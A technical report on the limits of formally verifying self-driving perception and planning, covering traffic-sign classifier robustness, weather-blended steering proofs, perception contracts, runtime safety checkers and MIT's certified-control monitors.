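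Widening the first network raised its ordinary accuracy to 85.4 percent but lowered its certified accuracy to 60.3 percent. Much of that drop may be due to solver timeouts, which rose from 6.6 percent of pictures to 14.3 percent, an increase larger than the drop itself. The wider network might be just as stable, but a developer could not prove it within the 1,000 seconds allowed per picture.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to signs, because the competition has no certified-training figures for them. Designers make signs easy to tell apart, which should reduce the drawback. But two speed limits may differ by only one digit, and in a 30-pixel image that digit is a few pixels wide.

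The closest figures for signs come from simplifying a network rather than training it for robustness. Postovan and Erașcu's 30-pixel network contains only binary parameters, which should make it the easiest of the three to express in the yes-or-no logic that some solvers use. It misreads 18.5 percent of German signs, while the 64-pixel network, which keeps a few thousand ordinary parameters, misreads 3.5 percent. Part of that difference comes from the smaller image. A developer who chose the simpler network to obtain a proof would get about five times as many errors and would so far have no proof.

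### What happens to signs on the road

Even a successful proof would cover few of the changes that real signs undergo. It would allow each pixel value to change by at most fifteen levels, about 6 percent of the brightness range, so it would not cover an image in which even one pixel goes from white to black.

| Condition | Effect on the image | Within 15 levels? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thin, even film of dust | all values shift slightly | possibly |
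| Splash of mud, or a sticker | some values change by 100 or more | no |
| Glare | part of the sign turns white | no |
| Tilted sign, or a view from the side | edges move by several pixels | no |
| Branch or lorry in front | part of the sign disappears | no |
| Foreign design | colours, border or symbol differ | no |
| Temporary board with text | the message may belong to no class | no |
| Sign held by a road worker | tilt, motion blur and a hand over the edge | no |

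This distance poorly matches what people see. If a tilt shifts a sign by one pixel in the image, a driver sees no difference, but every pixel along a black-and-white edge may change by 200 levels. The set also contains vast numbers of images with finely coordinated speckle that no weather would produce.

Enlarging the set doesn't solve this. *Testing Between the Test Cases* notes that a set of this kind large enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera can form. Darkening a white background from 230 to 40 requires an ε of 190. A uniformly mid-grey image is within 128 of every possible image, so with an ε that large, the sets around two different signs both contain it, and no classifier can be robust for both signs.

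People can also tamper with signs so that a network misreads them, and today's defences protect only against the kinds of alteration their designers anticipated.

Foreign designs are the only entry in the table for which Postovan and Erașcu give figures. Their 64-pixel network misreads more than three times as many Belgian signs as German ones, and about five times as many Chinese ones. These figures understate the problem, because Postovan and Erașcu removed every class without a German counterpart before testing, which left only 23 of the 62 Belgian classes and 15 of the 58 Chinese classes. If every class were equally common, the network would correctly name about a third of all Belgian signs and about a fifth of all Chinese ones. The real shares are probably higher, since common signs such as speed limits are more likely to have counterparts, but a proof of stability would not help with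 any sign that lacks a German counterpart.

### Signs without a class, and signs for somebody else

Postovan and Erașcu's networks compute a score for each of 43 kinds of sign and output the kind with the highest score. They have no output for "none of these", so they must classify a board reading "ramp closed" as a speed limit, a priority road or another sign on their list. A verification tool might even prove that the wrong classification is stable.

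The fixed list of sign classes is a more serious limitation than a small ε, because a better solver can't remove it. The specification compares the classifier's answers with each other, and every possible answer is wrong for a sign outside the list. A developer could add a 44th class for ramp closures, but temporary boards carry free text, and road crews can write new messages at any time.

Small images make this worse. If a board has 20 characters on a line, each gets 1.5 pixels of width in a 30-pixel image and about 3 in a 64-pixel one, too few to read. Small images are easier to verify because the solver has fewer values to bound. Developers may keep the input small for this reason or to save computing power, but either way the system can't read the text on such a board.

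Recognising the sign is not always enough either. A motorway exit may have a 60 km/h sign that applies only to the exit lane, and a car in the next lane that obeyed it would brake hard in fast traffic. A speed limit may apply only to lorries, or only when the road is wet. Some lorries carry a sticker on the back showing their own maximum speed, which looks much like a road sign. In each case the classifier may identify the sign correctly, but the cropped image does not show whether the sign applies to the car. The car has to work that out from the position of the sign, the layout of the road and any smaller plate underneath, and the robustness proof does not cover this step.

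### Describing the changes that really occur

The most direct way to address the mismatch is to replace the box of independent pixel values with changes that signs actually undergo. A developer might, for example, describe a tilt by one angle or an obstruction by its position and size, which leaves the solver with a few unknowns instead of thousands.

The 2026 competition offers some evidence that this helps. One of its benchmarks is named after CCTSDB, a data set of Chinese traffic signs, and varies only two numbers. Four tools settled all 39 cases, proving 11 and finding counterexamples in the other 28, so the network failed in 72 percent of cases. That is much better than no proofs in 45 cases, although the network is also much smaller, with about 100,000 parameters. It is hard to judge how realistic the changes are, because the organisers had not yet received a description of the benchmark.

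Camera movement is harder to verify. Another benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves or turns slightly. The best tools proved 93 of 100 cases in 2026, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in less than a millionth of a second. Since each such proof covers a fiftieth of a millimetre in total, a developer would need 50,000 of them to cover one metre of a car's approach to a sign.

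The steps are so small because the benchmark converts each movement back into a range of values for every pixel. Once the camera has moved far enough for a dark edge to pass over a pixel, that pixel's range runs from dark to light, and the tool again has to check unrealistic combinations of pixel values.

A learned model can generate the changes instead. In a third benchmark, a generative network slants images of handwritten digits, much as a sign looks slanted from the side, and a second network has to read them. In 2026, six tools settled all 72 cases and proved 64 of them. The proofs cover only the images that the generative network can produce, so a developer would need separate evidence that these include images of real slanted signs.

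Postovan and Erașcu cite *OccRob* (2023), in which Guo, Zhou and colleagues verified sign classifiers with part of the image covered. The networks had between 70 and 1,300 neurons and handled only some of the German sign classes. Postovan and Erașcu could not compare the networks' accuracy because *OccRob* does not report it.

A developer could also blend two images of the same scene. *Testing Between the Test Cases* does this for steering in fog and darkness, using pairs of images that a simulator renders from the same camera position. Blending an image of a clean sign with one of a muddy sign would cover every thickness of that splash of mud, but a splash elsewhere on the sign would need another pair.

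All these methods make the set of inputs covered by the proof more realistic, and the first results are encouraging for small networks. However, the methods still assume that the sign belongs to a known class.

### Rejecting an unfamiliar sign

A developer can deal with unknown signs by letting the classifier return no label, for example when its highest score is low or the image looks unlike anything in the training data. The car can then slow down, classify the sign again as it gets closer, or request help from a remote operator.

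False alarms limit how well this works, as they do when a car must detect that it is leaving its domain. Suppose a car passes 1,000 signs, 10 of them unfamiliar, and the rejection test catches 95 percent of unfamiliar signs but wrongly rejects 2 percent of familiar ones. The test will reject 9 or 10 unfamiliar signs and about 20 familiar ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms will be false. A car that slowed sharply for each alarm would annoy its passengers and the drivers behind it.

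Proofs are of little help here because nobody can describe the set of all unfamiliar signs. A tool could show that the network rejects one board and every image within a small distance of it, but that proof would not cover other boards. The competition's 45 cases do not test rejection, because every photograph belongs to one of the 43 German classes. The 39 Belgian and 43 Chinese classes that Postovan and Erașcu removed would make a good test set, because none has a German counterpart in the training data.

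### Checking the sign against a map

A map gives the car a second source of information about permanent signs. If the classifier misreads 3.5 percent of signs, the map is wrong for 1 percent of them, and the errors are independent, then both are wrong for about 1 sign in 2,900. A map can also record which lane a speed limit applies to, which the classifier cannot determine from a cropped image.

For temporary signs, the map's errors and the classifier's errors are not independent. As with the closed ramps in Phoenix, the map is out of date where the classifier is likely to encounter wording that was not in its training data.

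The developer also needs a rule for when the camera and the map disagree about the speed limit. If the car always follows the lower limit, it will brake on a motorway whenever the camera picks up a sign meant for the exit. If it always follows the map, it will ignore new signs. The developer can prove that the car follows whichever rule they choose, but needs road data to show that the rule is a good one.

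### Reading the words

Vision-language models take an image and text as input and produce text. Of these remedies, only vision-language models could handle a board nobody anticipated, because they can read "left lane closed, use ramp" without a predefined class for it. They also process the whole scene, so they may be able to identify which lane the board refers to.

Vision-language models are also far beyond the reach of current proofs. Most use transformers, a type of network that is difficult for solvers to verify. The transformers in the 2026 competition have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while vision-language models commonly have billions, and they classify only about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Even for these small transformers, with ε at a single brightness level, α,β-CROWN proved just 123 of 200 cases. A tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200,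 but it gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition. The benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not expose a faulty verifier, because they removed cases with known counterexamples.

A developer might instead let a large model read the board and have a small, verifiable network sort the resulting text into a few categories, such as "road closed" and "road open". The competition includes a similar task with questions put to chatbots. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons has to put every rewording of the sentence in the same category. In 2026, two tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. Some counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, because the tools search a box of numbers around the rewordings. The proofs cover only what happens after the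 language model has processed the text, so they would not cover a misread word on a road sign.

Evidence that a model reads road signs correctly has to be statistical. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model misunderstands fewer than one temporary sign board in 1,000, a developer must test it on about 3,000 boards without a single error. Those boards must also be representative of the ones the car will meet, so 3,000 photographs of the same few standard boards would not be enough.

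## Verifying camera-based steering in fog, darkness and low sun

A car spends far more time following a lane than reading signs, and correct steering is easier to define. A steering network outputs one number, and a developer can calculate how large an error in that number would take the car out of its lane. The input is harder to handle, because fog and darkness change the whole image, far beyond the small changes that proofs about sign recognition cover.

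In September 2026, three researchers at Western Michigan University described a way around this problem in *Testing Between the Test Cases*. They trained small end-to-end networks to steer a simulated car, then used bound propagation to calculate how far fog, night or low sun could push the steering off course.

### Bound propagation on two neurons

Take a network with one input s, which lies between 0 and 1, and two neurons A and B. Each neuron outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise:

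A = max(0, s)
B = max(0, 2s − 1)
steering = A − B

A tester who tried only the two ends, s = 0 and s = 1, would get zero steering both times, because both neurons output 0 at s = 0 and both output 1 at s = 1. But at s = 0.5, A outputs 0.5 and B still outputs 0, so the steering is 0.5.

Bounding each neuron separately, as in the example with sign pixels, puts A and B each between 0 and 1 and the steering between −1 and 1. This steering range is correct but four times as wide as the true range of 0 to 0.5, because the calculation treats A and B as if they varied independently.

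The researchers used an algorithm called CROWN, which reduces this problem by writing the limits as straight lines in s. A equals s throughout. B has a kink at 0.5, so CROWN encloses it between two lines, for example 0 below and s above. The steering then lies between s − s and s − 0, which gives a range of 0 to 1.

Cutting the input range at 0.5 removes the remaining error. The steering equals s below 0.5 and 1 − s above it, so the bound becomes 0 to 0.5. If the permitted limit were 0.6, the tool could certify the network after the cut but not before. A real network has thousands of kinks, so cuts rarely make the bound exact, but narrower pieces leave fewer kinks to enclose.

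The researchers cut their range into 16 pieces. With only four, the bound for one test case was 1.07 times the permitted limit. Ladner and colleagues describe more elaborate versions of CROWN that optimise the enclosing lines and split cases neuron by neuron. The researchers tried optimising the lines, but it took far longer and gained almost nothing, because their input had only one unknown.

### One number for the weather

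That unknown is the strength of the bad weather. At each camera position on the route, the CARLA driving simulator renders one clear image and one degraded by fog, night or low sun. The researchers then blend the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_degraded − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

A pixel with a brightness of 0.3 in the clear image and 0.7 in fog has a brightness of 0.4 at s = 0.25. All the pixels change together with s, so the verifier has one unknown instead of the 7,056 values in the smallest networks' input.

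The researchers needed a simulator because both images must come from exactly the same position. They considered a set of real photographs that pairs each bad-weather view with a clear one, but the photographs in each pair came from separate drives, so they also differed in viewpoint and in what was on the street.

When the sun is low, the surrounding terrain shades the whole of one of the two roads. ("Low sun" here does not mean glare.) The shade changes the image more than night does, because the simulated car switches on its headlights at night.

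### How much steering error the car can absorb

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car has 0.668 metres of room on each side. Suppose the steering is wrong by a small angle e, in radians. At speed v, a car with wheelbase L turns off course at a rate of ve/L. After t seconds it is heading vet/L away from the lane's direction, so it drifts sideways at v²et/L. Adding up this drift over T seconds gives

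offset = v²T²e / (2L).

The car drives at 8.94 m/s (20 mph), its wheelbase is 3.005 metres, and T is 1.85 seconds. An error of one radian would therefore produce an offset of 45.5 metres, and an error of 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees, would use up 0.668 metres. Full steering is 70 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.0120 of full steering.

T represents how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. The researchers fitted T to drives on the simulated highway, so some of the agreement they found there results from the fitting. However, the highway verdicts stay the same across a range of T whose highest value is 1.7 times its lowest, and the researchers used the same T on the other road. The tolerance also depends heavily on speed. At 60 mph, with the same T, it would shrink to a ninth of its size, or about 0.09 degrees.

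The researchers compare this tolerance with the average change in steering over the whole route. About every 14 metres, they calculate how far the weather moves the steering from its clear-weather value. They first used the change in the worst single image, but that test rejected networks that drove cleanly.

A certificate limits only the average steering error, which is much weaker than limiting the error at each position, and does not prove that the car stays in its lane. On the second road, which has 133 camera positions, an error of ten times the tolerance at three consecutive positions would add only 0.23 of the tolerance to the average. Yet it would last several seconds, long enough to take the car out of its lane unless the network corrected itself. Errors to the left and right also cancel in the average.

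### What happened on the two roads

The researchers used a highway loop and an urban arterial with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one network on clear images only and another on clear, fog, night and low-sun images. Each network drove three laps in each of its test conditions. The table gives the car's greatest distance from the lane centre (the limit is 0.67 metres) and the verifier's verdict.

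| Road and training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway, clear only | 0.40 m, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all conditions | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, all conditions | 0.59 m, not certified | 0.30 m, not certified | 0.67 m, certified |

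On the highway, the verifier's verdict matched the outcome of the drive in all six cases. The verifier even certified the network trained in clear conditions, without any fog, when it was tested in fog, and the car then stayed in its lane.

The arterial results are harder to interpret. For the clear-trained network at full strength, the average steering error was 0.69 times the tolerance in fog and 0.37 times in low sun, so a check only at full strength would have passed both. As in the two-neuron example, the error peaked at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance in fog at s = 0.41 and 1.87 times in low sun at s = 0.60. The researchers conclude that the failures lay between the test cases.

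That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The car left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog and low sun, even though the average error there was within the tolerance. A large error at s = 0.41 can't explain why the car left its lane at s = 1. A likelier explanation is that the average hid a large local error, perhaps in one of the tight corners. The verifier's verdict was therefore correct, but possibly for the wrong reason. The fog figure is also only just outside the tolerance, and setting T to 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85 would bring it within. Nobody has yet driven the networks at these intermediate strengths, though the researchers plan to.

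The arterial network trained on all conditions has the opposite problem. It drove cleanly in fog and at night but failed verification for both. The average stays within tolerance when the fog or darkness has the same strength at every camera position. But the proof lets the strength vary between positions, and some combinations raise the average to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. The network really would steer that way on those images, so the failure is not due to looser bounds.

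Fog is patchy, so some variation along the road is realistic, but the worst combination requires the fog to thicken and thin every 14 metres in exactly the pattern that always pushes the steering to the same side. A developer who insists on safety even in that case has to reject a network that drove well. The same network was certified only in low sun, where it used all the room in its lane. A developer who relied on the certificates would therefore allow the car to drive in low sun but not at night, when it never strayed more than 0.30 metres.

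The method is attractive because each calculation covers so many cases. Ten strengths at each of 133 positions give 10¹³³ combinations, and the verifier bounds them all in a few minutes, about as long as it takes to simulate one test case.

### What the researchers simplified or left out

Several choices made the proofs possible or at least easier:

| Choice | Reason | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
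| Small networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 neurons | bounds take longer to compute for larger networks | small networks are harder to train well |
| Wide networks rather than deep ones | at equal size, deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider | less freedom in the design |
| Steering only, at a constant 20 mph | simplicity, and one tolerance for the whole route | the car cannot slow down in fog |
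| No rain | CARLA draws rain at random, so two images cannot define it | no evidence about rain |

The researchers trained the small networks by distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to copy a larger "teacher" that already drives well. The teacher has about 107,000 neurons. The largest student, trained for the arterial road, has nearly as many, so it is shallower than the teacher but hardly smaller. Even then, fog remained difficult. The researchers trained another 16 students for the arterial road and gave them a stricter driving test, which none passed.

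They also excluded intersections. The highway runs end before an intersection, and on the arterial a conventional controller drives the car through two. The evidence therefore doesn't cover intersections, but the researchers don't say that the verifier required leaving them out.

### Whether a blend looks like fog

The simulator renders the images at both ends of the blend, but the images in between may not match any real weather. In uniform fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. Suppose the full-strength fog lets through half the contrast at 20 metres, and so 3 percent at 100 metres. Fog half as dense would let through 71 percent at 20 metres and 18 percent at 100. An equal blend of the clear and foggy images lets through 75 percent and 52 percent, so distant lane markings remain far too clear, although nearby ones look about right.

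Blended sunlight has a different fault. Real shadows move and lengthen as the sun sinks, but a blend shows faint copies of the old and new shadows on top of each other.

These differences matter only if they change the steering, which is hard to judge from how the images look. The researchers first tried a standard fog formula that matched CARLA's foggy images fairly well, but abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's. They report no similar comparison between their half-strength blends and thinner fog rendered by CARLA. Without one, it is uncertain whether the worst strength, 0.41, corresponds to any fog a car could meet, even in the simulator.

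### Bounding the error instead of the network

A perception contract avoids both the blend and the limit on network size. It is a bound on how wrong a camera system's estimates may be, such as its estimate of the car's distance from the lane centre. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into two steps. The developer proves that the car stays safe whenever the estimates are within the bound, then uses labelled data to check how often they fall within it. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with an imprecise speedometer. If the reading is never wrong by more than 5 mph, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping it at least 5 mph below the speed limit.

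The proof covers the steering controller and the car's motion, which engineers can write as equations, but not the camera network. Mitra and colleagues point out that tools for verifying networks cannot check the bound on the error in the network's position estimate, because that error depends on the car's true position, which is not an input to the network. Developers only test the network, so they can make it as large as they like.

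In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) calculated how large the error in the camera's estimates may be for a lane-keeping car on simulated straight roads. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into as many as 160 cells. For each cell, they calculated where the camera's estimates tend to centre and the smallest departure from there that would make the car follow the lane worse at the next step. They set the error bound just below that departure. In several cells, more than 90 percent of the camera's estimates fell within the bound.

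Almost none of the camera's estimates fell within the permitted error when the car was already centred and pointing straight ahead. The proof required that the tracking error never grow. A perfectly placed car has no tracking error, so any deviation would increase it, and the permitted error in the estimates shrinks to zero. Hsieh and colleagues consider this harmless because a centred car is in little danger, but it means the camera gets its lowest scores in the safest positions.

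In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) applied the idea to fog and rain. Their simulated car followed another vehicle along a lane, using one network to find the vehicle and another to find the lane. They tested the car in 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. The car was safe in all 54 when it had perfect information, but with the camera networks it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios and either crashed or left its lane in the other 45.

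A car on the road doesn't know its true position, so it can't tell whether an estimate is within the bound. Miao and colleagues therefore applied the contract in reverse. From each estimate, another network computes a set of positions the car might really be in, and the controller acts as if the car were in the most dangerous of them. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and those drives took on average 2.8 percent longer than with perfect information.

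On test data, the true position was inside the set 91.2 percent of the time. Miao and colleagues trace the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true position was outside the set, where their theorem does not apply. The controller also seems to matter. All three controllers used the same camera networks, but nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller and none with another.

A figure like 91.2 percent still leaves many estimates outside the bound, because a car makes many estimates every minute. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied an aircraft that lands by camera. They removed lighting conditions, including a sun angle whose glare hid the runway, until they could prove the landing safe under the contract. In 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions, 98.6 percent of the estimates were within the bound. Each landing involved about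 1,000 estimates, so on average about 14 per landing fell outside it. The proof requires every estimate to be within the bound, so it probably applied to few of the landings, though all 30 were safe. The contract was still useful for finding bad conditions, since eight of ten simulated landings failed under the conditions that Li and colleagues had removed.

### How far the proofs are from a deployed car

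The largest network in the CARLA study has 101,888 neurons. Perception networks can have billions of parameters, the numbers set in training, and Mitra and colleagues say this rules out formal verification for most realistic ones. Neurons and parameters are different quantities, so the figures don't give an exact ratio, but the gap is very large.

The limit on network size varies, though. Nath, Yin and Chou put the practical limit for planners at a few hundred neurons, while the steering proofs handle a hundred thousand because only one number varies in each image. Each further condition adds another number. If each condition is split into 16 pieces, fog alone needs 16 calculations at each camera position, fog combined with darkness needs 256, and five conditions together need more than a million.

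The highway networks also have a much narrower task than a deployed end-to-end system. They receive an image of 84 by 28 pixels and output a steering angle. They cannot brake for a car ahead, change lanes or cross a junction, while a deployed system has to do all of these at speeds where the steering tolerance is much smaller. For driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters, Mitra and colleagues report success with a different technique. It searches for failures in simulation, but finding none does not prove that none exist.

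## Dividing the work between learned and verifiable components

Current tools can't prove much about a large driving network. Developers who want both a proof and fluent driving therefore usually use learned components for behaviour that is hard to write down, and combine them with smaller components that they can verify.

*Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a freeway lane change. Moving into an empty lane is easy. It is much harder to decide whether to take a gap so short that the car would encroach on another driver's space, especially if that driver has just slowed a little, perhaps to make room, and the exit is near. Urmson, the chief executive of Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, argues that no simple set of logical statements gives the right answer.

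### One lane change in four designs

Suppose a car travelling at 90 km/h must move one lane to the right to reach an exit 300 metres ahead. Two cars in that lane, also at 90 km/h, have 45 metres between them. With the example values for RSS, the merging car needs a gap of 61 metres. Then the driver behind the gap slows by 2 metres per second. The merging car now must leave only 20 metres behind it instead of 28, which reduces the gap it needs to 53 metres. The gap grows to that length in about four seconds.

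In a hand-written planner, engineers might write the rule "change lanes if the gap meets the RSS distances". The car then waits four seconds for the driver behind to ease off and merges with about 200 metres to spare before its exit. If the driver never eases off, the car misses the exit or has to slow down and look for another gap. The engineers could add a rule that accepts a shorter gap when the driver behind seems to be yielding, but that driver may have slowed to look at a phone and may speed up again, so each such exception needs further conditions. Hand-written rules do let the developer prove that the planner never starts a lane change that its rules forbid, provided the measured distances and speeds are right.

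A learned planner with a runtime checker would probably propose merging as soon as the other driver started to slow down, because many people drive that way. The checker applies the same distance rule as before and rejects the proposal for four seconds, so the same proof about the gap holds. The learned planner still chooses the speed, the timing and which gap to aim for, so the approach may be smoother than one engineers wrote by hand. But if the other driver flashes their headlights to invite the car in, the checker still rejects the merge, because its formula contains only distances, speeds and braking limits.

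In the third design, the software generates many possible manoeuvres, removes those that break a hard rule, and uses a learned model to rank the rest. One common way to train the ranking gives each manoeuvre a reward r and treats the probability that an expert driver would choose it as proportional to eʳ. Training adjusts the rewards until the choices that experts really made become as probable as possible. With invented rewards, the ranking might change like this when the driver behind eases off:

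| Manoeuvre | Reward before | Probability before | Reward after | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merge at once | 1 | 23% | 3 | 69% |
| Slow down and merge behind both cars | 2 | 63% | 2 | 25% |
| Stay in lane and miss the exit | 0.5 | 14% | 0.5 | 6% |

The car would now merge without waiting, unless the hard rules include the RSS distances. In that case, the software removes this manoeuvre before ranking it, and the car waits as it would with a checker. If the rules only require the car to stay on the road and stop at red lights, the learned ranking alone decides whether to merge, and the proof doesn't cover the gap.

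An end-to-end system with little explicit checking maps camera images directly to a trajectory. It can respond to cues that nobody listed, such as the flashed headlights or the dip of the other car's nose as it brakes. It would probably merge at once, but it might also merge in front of a driver who wasn't yielding, and the developer would have no written rule to check the decision against. The developer could only find out how often that happens by counting such merges.

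### What a checker can approve

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the usual parts of a checker, which researchers often call a safety filter: a fallback, a monitor that calculates a safety margin, and a mechanism that determines when to use the fallback. Most existing filters make a yes-or-no decision, intervening only when the margin falls below a minimum and otherwise leaving the command alone.

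The idea of backing up a complex controller with a simpler one is older than self-driving cars. The Boeing 777 has a complex flight controller and a simpler one, derived from the 747, that keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits. The Simplex architecture generalizes this approach. Engineers work out the set of states from which the simple controller can always recover, and the system switches to that controller at the edge of that set. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Control* that Simplex works less well for cars because it assumes that control is the complicated part. In a car, the hardest part is interpreting the sensor data, and the simple controller usually relies on the same interpretation as the complex one.

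A checker limits what the car can do because it can approve only manoeuvres whose safety it can express. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from simulated highway merging, where a filter replaces the learned action when the distance to the nearest vehicle falls below a margin. Because the filter checks only distance, it treats a car 15 metres behind and closing fast the same as one 15 metres behind and dropping back. A margin wide enough for the first car will reject many safe merges in front of the second.

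Even rare false rejections add up. If a checker evaluates ten trajectories a second and wrongly rejects one in 100,000, it will intervene without need about once every three hours. Some of these interventions will be brief enough for nobody to notice, but others will be unexplained braking in fast traffic. (More than half of the rejections in Pek's Munich recordings were false alarms.)

A checker also misses hazards that its model leaves out. A checker that tests only whether objects block the path may treat a flooded road as clear. If the checker takes its list of objects from the planner's perception software, neither the checker nor the planner can account for a pedestrian missing from that list. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls this a common-cause failure and warns that it can arise from a shared camera stream, map or internal state. A checker with its own sensors avoids some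 of these failures, but it needs its own perception software.

In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a driving system that accepts or rejects proposed trajectories, the car brakes if no trajectory passes the check. Braking doesn't have to pass the check, so it comes with less assurance than a manoeuvre that did. Pek's method, by contrast, always gives the car a fallback that the software has already proved safe. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, the August 2026 survey, adds that emergency braking can cause discomfort and rear-end collisions if triggered too often.

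Most checkers also consider only the next few seconds. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that such methods focus on avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable surface, and proposes checking whether the vehicle can still complete its trip. A car looking for a gap before its exit could pass every safety check by staying in its lane and still miss the exit.

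### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to keep perception out of the part that needs a proof. They wanted a monitor to be verifiable (small enough to prove correct), tolerant (intervening only when necessary), and sensitive (preventing collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions).

A monitor can fairly easily combine any two of verifiability, sensitivity to real obstacles, and tolerance of harmless ones. A monitor that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. To be both sensitive and tolerant, a monitor has to tell real obstacles from harmless ones. In snow, for example, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, picks up reflections from snowflakes. If a simple monitor brakes when 10 percent of the reflections are too close, it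 can miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10 percent of the view. Lowering the threshold catches the motorcycle but may stop the car for snow on an empty road. Software that filters out the snow would help, but it would make the monitor harder to verify.

Certified control relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. For each action it proposes, the main driving software must submit a certificate containing the action, some of the original sensor readings, and sometimes an interpretation of them, such as where the lane lines are. A monitor checks whether these readings show that the action is safe. Digital signatures from the sensors would prevent the driving software from inventing readings, so it could only choose which ones to submit.

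#### The lidar test

The lidar certificate is for continuing straight ahead. Each reading shows that a laser pulse travelled from the car to some point without hitting anything on the way. The monitor checks that the readings all lie beyond the car's stopping distance, that they extend across the whole lane, and that neighbouring readings are close together.

The proof assumes that the first and last points on a line lie within a distance δ of the lane's edges and that neighbouring points are at most δ apart. Any object in the lane wider than δ must overlap at least one point, because no gap is large enough to hold it. If such an object stood within the stopping distance, it would have blocked the pulse at that point and shortened the reading. The same reasoning applies between rows, so the certificate rules out any obstacle wider than the horizontal spacing and taller than the vertical spacing.

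The driving software filters out snow by labelling points with unusually few neighbours as snowflakes and leaving them out of the certificate. The monitor doesn't need to check how the software chose those points, because if the remaining points are dense enough, the lane is clear of large obstacles whatever was removed.

Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when there was enough room ahead. Then they changed the driving software so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which represented fallen branches. The missing points left a hole in the certificate, so the monitor rejected it.

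The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the software that filters the snow and builds the certificate has 2,162. This difference matters because verification takes so much effort. The team behind the seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for roughly 10,000 lines of code. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code and the argument about points are correct, and they also checked the argument with an automatic solver for rows of fewer than 100 points.

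An earlier version of the monitor had 82 lines. The researchers shortened it by making the driving software sort the points beforehand, which also removed Python's sorting function from the part that needed a proof.

The guarantee is credible but narrow. In *Certified Control*, the earlier version of the paper, Chow, Richmond and colleagues give an example setting that rules out obstacles wider than 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres, but only those wider than 90 centimetres at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph. That width limit is enough to detect a car but not a motorcycle. If the scanner's 16 rows are two degrees apart, the vertical gaps between them are 3.4 metres at that distance, so the proof wouldn't rule out an ordinary car either. Thin horizontal objects such as parking barriers can fall between rows even close to the car. The monitor may also stop the car unnecessarily, because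 a paper bag can leave the same hole in a certificate as a falling rock.

#### The lane-marking tests

A second certificate concerns lane lines. The driving software submits a camera image and two curves that it estimates are the edges of the lane. The monitor first checks whether the curves are roughly parallel and about as far apart as road-building rules require, which is 12 feet on an American freeway. Then it filters the image for edges and bright areas and checks whether the curves line up with the lane markings.

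The researchers ran the monitor on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The monitor caught several incorrect lane lines, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. In tests with the small car, the researchers stuck extra tape to the floor to confuse a simple lane detector, and the monitor rejected the incorrect lines every time.

It also rejected valid scenes. At a traffic light, a queue of cars hid the markings, so the image contained no evidence of the lane. Elsewhere a right-hand line had faded so much that its match with the proposed curve fell below the threshold. A human driver has little trouble with either case, since the road and the other cars show where the lane is. Neither version of the paper reports how often such rejections occurred, so the tests can't show how much they would delay a real car.

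Chow and colleagues reply that the monitor exposes weak evidence that was already there. Developers who are willing to let cars drive on faded lines can lower the threshold, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also suggest that self-driving cars may need better road markings. Better markings would not help with a queue at the lights, for which they propose combining evidence from several images.

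Driving software can also mistake other bright lines for lane markings. The researchers mention dashcam footage in which a Tesla on Autopilot nearly hit a concrete barrier, presumably because its software took a band of sunlight for a lane line. The geometric check rejected an image from that footage, but false lines could pass it in other cases. A third certificate therefore adds lidar readings to show that the lines lie on the ground. When the researchers put one of two tape lines on a raised platform, the monitor rejected it. However, the monitor had to accept the driving software's estimate of where the ground was, which was unreliable on steep or uneven roads.

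The lane monitors are not yet verified, and they are slow. One check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, and a car at 90 km/h travels 4.5 metres in that time. Jackson and colleagues consider this speed of checking to be within a factor of ten of what a production car needs.

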